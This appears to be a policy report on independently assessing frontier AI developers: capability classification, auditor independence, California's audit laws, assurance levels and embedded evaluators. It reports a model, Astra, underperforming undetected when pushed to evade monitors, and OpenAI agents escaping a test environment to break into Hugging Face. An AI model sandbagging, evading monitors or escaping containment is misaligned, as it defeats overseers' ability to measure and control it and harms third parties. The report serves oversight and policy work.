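In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. Under its framework, a model can reach this level in either of two ways:

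- It finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention.
- It plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

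This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. To confirm the classification, an assessor would need to know whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" systems. It should ask for the complete list of targets, including the ones Astra failed to break into, and for logs showing how much the experts helped. The software's maintainers could confirm that the flaws were new. The assessor should also test the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, against the same definition, because OpenAI may have been late to recognise the Critical level.

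The version OpenAI tested also matters. Its charts for the V8 test show the version of Astra available to approved users of a defensive security programme, which lacks some of the public product's restrictions. That is the right choice for measuring ability, but readers can learn little from the results about what an ordinary customer could do. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also warned of safeguards that might interrupt legitimate work.

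Anthropic's classification includes a finding that a model lacks a capability, which is harder to confirm than a finding that it has one. The company calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. It treated Claude Opus 5, released in July, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model too and gave it the same protections as Opus 5.

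The CB-1 half is fairly easy to assess. Since Anthropic treats the model as having the capability, the assessor only has to show that the corresponding safeguards are in place. The CB-2 half is harder because it depends on showing that the model lacks a capability. In *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for two earlier models, Anthropic called its decision that they fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that one of them, Mythos 5, could give well-resourced attackers significant help without safeguards.

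MCNAIR, an outside group, has examined the public evidence for a later model, Mythos 5.1. Its *Review of the CB Risk Determination* found that most of Anthropic's argument rested on sessions in which people probed the model and it failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or reliable technical guidance. Such sessions can reveal weaknesses that an automated test misses, but the result depends on who took part and how hard they tried. The assessor therefore needs the transcripts, the participants' qualifications and the score that would have counted as reaching the threshold, with proof that Anthropic set that score beforehand.

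The definition of CB-2 has also changed, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. It used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and it now requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold sounds harder to reach. An assessor could test this by grading the same transcripts under both definitions.

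Finally, a model might deliberately do badly in evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform without them detecting it. This is a bigger problem for negative findings than for positive ones, because a model can hide an ability but can't fake an attack that works. To confirm that a model falls short of CB-2, an assessor would need evidence from the developer that the model was trying.

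### A graded scheme of review

Since each basis misses something, a regulator could use all of them and assign a developer to the highest grade any of them indicates. The grades could range from a signed declaration to a full audit.

| Grade | Who is in it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Developers of general-purpose models below 10^25 operations with no sign of a dangerous ability | The developer reports its compute, its revenue, any model it started from and the results of basic safety tests. A named executive signs the report, and the regulator checks a random sample. |
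| Document review | Developers of any model above 10^25 operations, and of smaller specialised models in fields such as protein design | An assessor reads the unredacted framework and test results, puts questions to staff and confirms or changes the grade. |
| Full audit | Developers with a model that has reached, or may soon reach, one of their severe capability thresholds, and large developers within about a year of the state of the art | An assessor interviews staff, inspects internal records and runs its own tests. |

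ESM3 would receive a document review despite its low compute, and Larkfield would receive a full audit because of its smaller model. The scheme would also weaken the incentive to stay just below a threshold. A developer that stopped at 9 × 10^24 operations would avoid the document review only if its tests showed nothing worrying and the regulator didn't pick it for a check.

Full audits can vary in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. They propose the lowest as a baseline for frontier AI in general and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.

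### Does a developer that sets its own tier choose its own scrutiny?

Developers can, to some extent, influence how much scrutiny they receive. Anthropic, for example, judges for itself whether the conditions for its full external review are met. A developer that wants less scrutiny can reach a more modest conclusion about its model, and outsiders would have trouble proving it wrong.

The Astra case is evidence against this, because OpenAI put the model in its highest cyber tier even though this meant delays and stronger safeguards. But a company also gains some prestige from having the first model at that level. One voluntary upgrade also doesn't show how many models at other companies should have been placed in a higher tier but weren't.

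Medical device manufacturers also choose their own risk class, but the law defines the classes, and a notified body checks the choice for most devices above the lowest class. The EU AI Act has a weaker version of this check. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model that nobody reported, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the text.

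So the objection is a good reason not to let a developer's capability levels alone decide its tier. It is a much weaker reason to forbid self-classification altogether, since the developer knows its model best and usually has the first evidence of danger. In the graded scheme, a capability finding could raise a developer's grade above the one set by compute, but could not lower it below that. The regulator should also let assessors raise a grade on their own evidence. It should judge a model under the threshold definition in force when testing began, as well as under any later one.

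The developer would still supply the compute figures. An assessor can compare them with invoices from cloud companies, but if the developer owns its data centres, the assessor would need the chips' usage logs instead.

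## Choosing an assessor and keeping it independent

A full audit of a frontier developer requires people who can judge tests of dangerous models, trace decisions through company records and keep secrets. Few organisations can do all of this, and those that can may depend on the developer for fees or access. Whoever appoints an assessor has to consider its skills and what it would lose by reporting unfavourable findings.

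### The candidates

A regulator doesn't have to win the developer's business. The European Commission can demand documents under the AI Act, and the developer can't replace it with a friendlier regulator. State AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, employ specialists who test frontier models, though they generally need the developer's agreement. Both are mainly publicly funded. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless advise against relying entirely on governments for the expertise, capacity and agility that assessment requires. Public bodies also face their own pressures, since a government that hopes Larkfield will build a data centre in its country might not welcome a harsh report on the company.

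Homewood and colleagues rate six kinds of private firm on five criteria. The "Big Four" are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| Type of firm | Knowledge of frontier AI | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling of sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | Low | High | High | High | High |
| Evaluation firms (METR, Apollo Research) | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
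| Consulting firms (McKinsey, Accenture) | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms (BABL AI, Holistic AI) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security auditors (NCC Group, Mandiant) | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are the authors' judgement, and at least one of the authors works for METR, which is one of the candidates. The ratings date from 2025, when no evaluation firm had carried out a compliance review. METR has since reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report, but that wasn't a compliance review.

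Law firms have an unusual advantage as assessors because, in many countries, attorney-client privilege can protect what they learn. This benefits the developer more than the public, since the privilege might also keep a damaging finding from a regulator.

No type of firm scores high on everything, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combining them. They treat a Big Four firm alone as the minimum and a Big Four firm with an evaluation firm as a more ambitious choice. The Big Four firm knows how to run a compliance review, protect confidential files and produce a report that shareholders will trust, but has little experience with frontier models. The evaluation firm understands the models and their safeguards but has little experience with compliance work.

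In a review of Larkfield, the accountants could use contracts, invoices and time records to establish whether outside testers spent the promised fourteen days attacking the weapons filter. The evaluation firm could read the testers' logs and judge whether they tried anything difficult. Working alone, the accountants might approve fourteen days of weak testing, and the evaluation firm might miss that testing took place on only four days.

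The developer can hire the firms separately, hire them as a consortium, or hire one that subcontracts to the other. Combinations of firms cost more to set up and can confuse staff about who is doing what. They can also make responsibility unclear, so that logs go unchecked because the accountants and the evaluators each assume the other checked them.

A similar combination is already on sale for AI agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute AICPA and the company AIUC, which pairs a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in the market's growth. She says neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system, which is consistent with Homewood and colleagues' ratings.

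Finding an assessor with enough capacity is harder than finding one with the right skills. Homewood and colleagues warn that the Big Four may consider this market too small and too risky for their reputations, while evaluation firms have few staff. The work can also be expensive. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and METR investigated. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided free. The model came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. METR therefore relied on the company it was investigating for both the model and the computing power to run it.

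### How dependence affects the findings

In most current arrangements, the developer picks the assessor, pays any fee and decides whether to invite it back. Medical device manufacturers also choose and pay their notified bodies, as PIP did. This can affect the findings even without bribery. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors want to keep large clients, especially in a concentrated market, and that a small auditor may earn much of its income from one of them. There are so few frontier developers that an evaluation firm can't easily replace one it offends.

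Losing access can matter to an assessor as much as losing fees, so even a nonprofit that charged nothing would feel pressure to keep its access. California Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators have told her they need to be careful because they want developers to let them back in. A METR employee described the same "soft pressure" at a California Senate hearing in October, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

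Two financial failures show how payment can corrupt an assessment.

Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled loans together and paid credit rating agencies to grade the bundles. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Scholl explains that if an agency's employee thought a bundle didn't deserve the top grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. A strict agency therefore lost the fee without protecting investors, because the bundle got its top grade anyway. The government had certified the agencies, but that didn't help, because the penalties came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

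Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, also sold Enron consulting services worth millions of dollars. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client. An auditor that sells its client other services has a reason to be lenient even if the client could never find another auditor. Andersen's other customers left after the scandal, so its reputation did matter, but by then Enron's employees had lost their jobs and pensions.

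The Enron problem complicates the pairing that Homewood and colleagues suggest. The evaluation firm that knows Larkfield's models best has probably already tested them for Larkfield. If it then reviews whether Larkfield's testing was good enough, it is partly reviewing its own work and may risk losing its next testing contract. Homewood and colleagues recommend a reviewer that sells the developer no other services, including model evaluations. This rule leaves fewer firms to choose from, but it is sensible, and the reviewer can still read the evaluation firm's results.

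Individual assessors can have conflicts even when their employer doesn't. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some will have come from AI companies and may still own shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope to work for the developer later.

### California's rules for auditors

California became the first American state to regulate who may audit AI, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 sets basic rules for all auditors, and SB 813 creates a more demanding status that an auditor can apply for.

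Under California's AB 1405, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state from January 1, 2029 without registering with its Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a review of whether a developer does so probably qualifies, but a review of whether the framework is adequate may not.

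A registered auditor must tell the agency which standards it applies and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate. The main independence rules are:

- The auditor must not have a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such an interest by itself.
- It must not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed for the client.
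- It must not assign a person to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- No one working on the audit may seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the client until their part in it is over.

These rules deal with the problem at Enron, whose auditor also earned consulting fees from it, much better than with the problem at credit rating agencies, which are chosen and paid by the issuers they rate. The law would bar an auditor whose consulting income could reasonably be expected to affect its judgement, but the client still chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a different one next year.

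The 12-month bar also doesn't stop auditors from joining a developer they have just audited. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months after completing the audit, but legislators dropped this requirement. An auditor could therefore finish a favourable report on Larkfield and apply for a job there a few days later.

Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. After an accident, these records should show what the auditor saw and why it was satisfied. The client receives the report, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

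The law treats licensed accountants who comply with their profession's standards as meeting its requirements on independence and the content of reports. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. The agency can investigate other auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the Attorney General, but it must first give them notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

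SB 813 creates the status of independent verification organisation (IVO), a term the federal FRONTIER Act also uses. The agency will give this status to auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO can charge those companies market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's status. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence.

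Developers do not have to hire an IVO, so the law's influence depends partly on what they gain from an audit. Suppose that people injured in an attack sue Larkfield because its model helped the attackers. In an early version of the bill, certification would have given Larkfield a defence to liability. Under another version, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured people proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that meets a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's summary describes the meaning of this as unclear but suggests that courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor. An audit might also hurt Larkfield if the auditor had warned of the weakness that the attackers used.

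Legislators also removed much of the state's role in setting standards. In an earlier version, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, a state commission would have written both minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI. Under the final law, the agency sets the criteria for becoming an IVO, but applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could use different tests on the same model.

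Newsom soon decided that the timetable was too slow. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on September 18, moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 1, 2028 to May 1, 2027, and the deadline for the register from January 1, 2029 to December 1, 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029, so auditors will be able to register about a year before they have to.

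The order also asked for advice on stronger laws, including whether to place IVOs inside developers' offices and have them verify safety frameworks. The resulting recommendations, which Newsom presented on November 18, would require independent testing and verification, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed verifiers would give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state would also consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. The recommendations have no legal force unless the Legislature acts, and legislators couldn't introduce bills until they returned on December 7.

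### Would a market of verifiers reward good work?

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, as the bill's source. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants to separate the technical question of whether a model is safe from the political question of how much safety to demand. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed a similar system. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on California's November recommendations.

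In the common idea, as Scholl describes it, the government sets standards for outcomes and licenses private organisations to verify that developers meet them. A developer that joins must get a certificate from one of these organisations and receives some protection from lawsuits in return. An organisation whose clients don't meet the standards can lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark would also let these organisations impose meaningful penalties on their clients.

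This approach is attractive because verifiers would compete to find better ways of measuring safety. A government agency might take years to replace a detailed test procedure that had stopped working, whereas a private verifier could do it in weeks and win clients with the improvement. Brundage and colleagues favour a private auditing sector for similar reasons, but want more controls on it.

Scholl thinks competition among verifiers would reward speed and low cost. Developers want as little oversight as possible, as builders do with fire codes. People who buy a building usually want the code enforced, because their property could burn down. But if a model helps someone attack a third party, neither the developer nor its customers suffer all the harm, and some customers may prefer a developer that spends less on verification and more on features. The verifier that checks only the legal minimum,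 quickly and cheaply, would then win the business. Penalties don't solve this, because a verifier that punishes its clients will lose them.

Supporters can partly answer this concern by pointing to verifiers' reputations. Homewood and colleagues note that companies typically seek highly reputable auditors, which gives auditors a reason to stay honest. A developer that needs to reassure banks and governments would gain little from a certificate that nobody respects. But reputation only keeps verifiers honest if outsiders can tell good ones from bad ones. With catastrophic risk they mostly can't, because a lax verifier and a strict one could both go ten years without a disaster among their clients. For the same reason, the threat of losing a licence over poor outcomes may come too late to change anyone's behaviour.

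Under California's final law, an audit no longer decides a lawsuit or creates a presumption in the developer's favour, so developers have less reason to shop for a lenient IVO, or to hire one at all. Compulsory audits would restore demand, but they would also restore the temptation to shop for leniency if developers still chose the auditor. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology says companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment only serves to satisfy a law, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

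Scholl is right about the incentives when developers choose their verifiers. He is less convincing when he argues that random assignment, a remedy discussed for the rating agencies, would destroy the incentive to innovate. A regulator could test verifiers on systems with planted flaws and assign more work to those that found the most, so verifiers would still compete, but for the regulator's approval.

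### Comparing the remedies

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that each contribution would have been about $10 million to $50 million in 2025, or roughly what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Even the lowest contribution would cover the computing costs of 25 investigations like METR's, but not the staff costs. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Anthropic has endorsed the general idea of pooled payment. Developers would no longer choose their assessors or pay them directly, but a company could stop contributing after a bad report unless the fund were financed by a compulsory levy.

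If a regulator assigned the auditors, developers couldn't shop for a lenient one, even if they still paid for the audit. The regulator would need to know the field well, because a firm excellent at computer security may be useless for reviewing biological risks. With so few qualified firms, it would also often have to choose between one with a conflict of interest and one with less experience. The assigned auditor would still depend on the developer's cooperation unless the law guaranteed access.

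Cooling-off periods address individuals' conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues want them for people moving from developers to auditors and for those moving back. These periods shrink the pool of available staff, since many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at a developer. Restoring the 12-month wait that California dropped would shrink the pool less than lengthening the existing bar, because it wouldn't stop any experienced person from becoming an auditor, though it might deter some. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest rotating assessors after a set period, as the United Kingdom requires for listed companies, so that assessors and developers don't get too comfortable with each other.

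Brundage and colleagues also call for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. A nonprofit would write standards for the government to approve and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Accreditation would have tiers and endorsements for specialities, so a firm could qualify to audit cybersecurity without qualifying for biology. California's agency comes close to this role, but AB 1405 provides for investigations of reported violations, not routine inspections. A lenient audit may never be reported, because it pleases both the client and the auditor. An overseer could catch some of these audits by re-examining a random sample, using the records that auditors have to keep. The agency expected even an earlier, simpler version of AB 1405 to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations'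 *AB 1405* (2025).

An assessor would be most independent if a regulator assigned it and a levy funded its work, because the developer would then control neither the choice of assessor nor the money. Cooling-off periods and an overseer would also help, but neither would have stopped the banks from shopping for ratings.

For now, developers hire their own auditors, and Illinois will require them to do so from 2028. Larkfield could still give up some of its control. The independent members of its board could choose the auditor and appoint it for three years, during which Larkfield could not dismiss it over an unwelcome finding. Larkfield could also publish the fee and everything else it gives the auditor, including free use of its models. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking developers to use evaluators that disclose their conflicts of interest and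 keep full editorial control. The letter also suggests giving several groups access to the same developer. If two of them found that Larkfield's filter was easy to break and one praised it, readers would have reason to question the favorable report.

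## Giving the assessor access and stating how far the evidence reaches

An independent assessor can still reach the wrong conclusion if it sees only what the developer chose to show. Its access determines which findings it can check itself and which depend on the developer's claims, and readers need to know which are which.

### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about a developer can be structural, procedural, operational or technical. Structural evidence concerns who holds which powers. Procedural evidence is the written instructions that staff are supposed to follow. Operational evidence is the records that people and machines produce as they work, and what staff say in interviews. Technical evidence comes from testing or inspecting the models and their safeguards.

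| Kind | Example from Larkfield | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | The document that lets the safety officer block a release | Someone has the authority to stop an unsafe release | Whether the officer has ever used that authority, or would keep her job if she did |
| Procedural | The instructions for the fourteen-day attack on the weapons filter | Larkfield has planned the test and set a pass mark | Whether the test took place |
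| Operational | The testers' invoices, their logs and their messages to the safety officer | What people did, and in what order | Anything that happened outside the recorded systems |
| Technical | The assessor's own attempts to get past the filter | How one version of the filter coped with those attempts | How it would cope with other attacks, or who decided that the result was good enough |

Assessors go wrong when they use one kind of evidence to support a claim that needs another. The notified body that certified PIP's breast implants had good procedural evidence but no technical evidence about the implants on sale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, similarly warns that reviews of written safety arguments reveal little about how a safeguard performs under stress, because the documents describe the intended design.

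Technical evidence can also mislead. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A model that answers typed questions safely may still do damage when it has tools and works on its own for hours.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, it assumes less and examines all the relevant systems, processes and risks. At the top level, it can rule out that the company deceived it about anything important.

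Suppose Larkfield claims that it tested its newest model before any of its engineers used it. Its safety team says testing ended on April 9, 2027, and internal use began on April 12. The table applies the four levels to this claim. The Larkfield example is illustrative and not part of the proposal.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it takes on trust | What it could conclude | Feasible now? |
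|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The test report, written answers to questions, and remote access to the model | The dates, and that this is the model the engineers use | Larkfield has a test report dated April 9, and the auditor's own tests gave similar results | Yes. This was the best existing practice in January 2026. |
| AAL-2 | Also the internal approval, usage logs, original test records and interviews | That the logs are complete and nobody has altered them | The records and interviews agree that testing ended three days before the first logged use | Within reach, as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
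| AAL-3 | Also direct access to the systems that produce the logs, for every team and data centre | That Larkfield has disclosed all its data centres | Nobody used the model before April 9 on any system that Larkfield disclosed | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Also a way to check how Larkfield uses its computers that doesn't depend on Larkfield's records | Nothing that could change the answer | Testing came first, and Larkfield did not hide any earlier use | Not yet |

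The second level could reveal a problem that the first would miss. The auditor might find in the logs that five engineers used an unfinished version of the model to write code on April 2. Larkfield might reply that this was a different model, since training hadn't ended. The auditor would then have to check how the framework defines "model" and "internal use". If it defines neither, the auditor should report both the early use and the ambiguity.

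A higher level makes the auditor surer of the claim without making the claim more important. Even an AAL-4 audit would establish only that testing came before use, and the tests could still have been too easy.

### What outside testers usually see

Brundage and colleagues write that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. When developers share more, they usually do so through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

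In one of the better examples, METR (2026) disclosed the terms of its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could send requests to the final model and to a "railfree" version. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about its safety claims. METR signed a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post.

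That gave METR strong technical evidence about one model. For evidence about the company, it still depended largely on OpenAI's answers.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out three limits of testing a finished model shortly before release. A model may do serious harm inside the company long before then, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, therefore wants assessors to work inside the company with the same access as an employee. It was preparing to offer this service at the time, but the first two limits apply whoever does the assessment.

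The Frontier Model Forum wants something more modest. It says outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety work but can't replace it, and it describes three functions for them:

- Confirmation: the assessor repeats the developer's tests, reviews their design, or checks whether the results support the conclusion.
- Robustness: the assessor applies methods of its own choosing, including attacks on the safeguards.
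- Supplementation: the assessor supplies expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

Supplementation is useful, but it is closer to contract work than to independent review. Confirmation is difficult because the assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules to repeat a test. The Forum warns that some of this may be too sensitive to share. A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so two tests run in good faith may produce different results.

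The Forum and Apollo disagree mainly over who decides how deep an assessment goes. In the Forum's account, developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. That approach is reasonable for planning a model test, but it is poorly suited to discovering what a developer has overlooked or would prefer not to discuss. The Forum doesn't claim otherwise, since its report leaves broader audits and legal compliance reviews out of scope.

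### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face shows how much an outside group can learn after an incident. The AI agents that broke in had escaped from the closed environment of an OpenAI cybersecurity test.

Three people carried out the inquiry, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. OpenAI's known contribution to the cost was free use of one of its models.

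The three had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned in their report that these agents have much worse judgement than human researchers and are much less reliable. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' work often left out key details, was wrong or overconfident, or was very hard to understand. He also said that researchers lack good ways to understand what AI agents are doing, and what they are aiming at, when many work together.

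Findings about what the agents did are therefore more reliable than findings about why they did it. A person can check a log entry showing that an agent sent a command, but to explain the agents' aims, the team had to interpret a huge number of messages, most of which it had not read itself.

More access alone wouldn't have solved this. Three people with every permission an OpenAI employee has would still have run out of time after six days. They also examined only one event. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, describes it as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. That number is an allegation, but nobody could confirm or refute it by investigating a single attack.

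### Embedded assessors

TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that many researchers think outside observers working permanently inside OpenAI could have prevented the incident. This is hard to prove, but it helps explain why Anthropic pledged in September to admit independent evaluators with employee-level access, and why OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same.

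On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi quotes much of the announcement and of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce details its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | What it can publish |
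|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | Samples of unfinished versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, after redactions |
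| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | A report, after redactions and without results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, with no public definition | Some of its lessons, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

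METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring systems, but the two sides haven't agreed on the scope. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions.

These agreements go beyond AAL-1 by giving the assessors evidence that METR didn't have in June, such as training data and records of flagged behaviour. But AAL-2 also calls for a broader look at the company, and each of these assessments covers a narrow technical question. As thezvi points out, none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so favourable reports would not show that it does.

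Publication is more restricted than it appears from the table. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

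This rule sensibly guards against relying on one employee's recollection, which may be wrong, but its effect depends on what else the assessor can see. With access to the usage logs, Larkfield's auditor could verify an engineer's report of the early use on April 2 and publish it. Without the logs, the auditor would need Larkfield to confirm an embarrassing fact about itself.

Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides each request. Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce promises to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

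Critics complain that none of this amounts to employee-level access, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says the scopes are very narrow and only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee approaches Apollo's team and OpenAI hasn't approved that employee, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

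METR had asked for more access too. In October, it wrote that independent researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its agreement with METR is narrower than METR's proposal.

Several former insiders agree with the critics. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with the Hugging Face inquiry, apparently over information they shared in an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for the inquiry, wrote on X that Altman's promise had been an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly. The three have a grievance, but they also know how earlier outside reviews worked.

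OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and ask the company for a statement about something they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

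The reply is fair on standards and on how new the arrangement is, but it doesn't answer the complaint about staff. An employee is unlikely to confide in an assessor who has to call the company first, and the recent firings make that even less likely, whatever the reasons for them.

*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research said on or before December 4 that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If this short report is accurate, Apollo may be unable to answer some of its four questions, including whether models have worked against OpenAI during internal use.

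Anthropic made its pledge first but seems to have been slower to carry it out. In mid-November, TecnoAndroid described OpenAI as apparently the first company to act on the idea. METR has reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report. On November 5, it also published a report on how much AI speeds up the company's model development. NPR presents that report as an example of the outside evaluation that companies used before embedded programmes. Both reviews gave the public useful information, but neither fulfils a promise of continuing, employee-level access.

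### Security as a reason to limit access

Developers have serious reasons not to give assessors full access. Each extra person or computer with access to a model's weights gives thieves another way to steal them. Describing in detail how a weapons filter works could help someone get around it, which is why the Frontier Model Forum says documentation has to balance completeness with security. Companies also worry about trade secrets. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility.

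Assessors and developers have several ways to reduce the danger, though most of them also give the developer more control.

- **Working on site.** Transluce's staff will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, so sensitive files can stay on the company's own systems. This protects the files, but the developer may be able to see what the assessor searches for.
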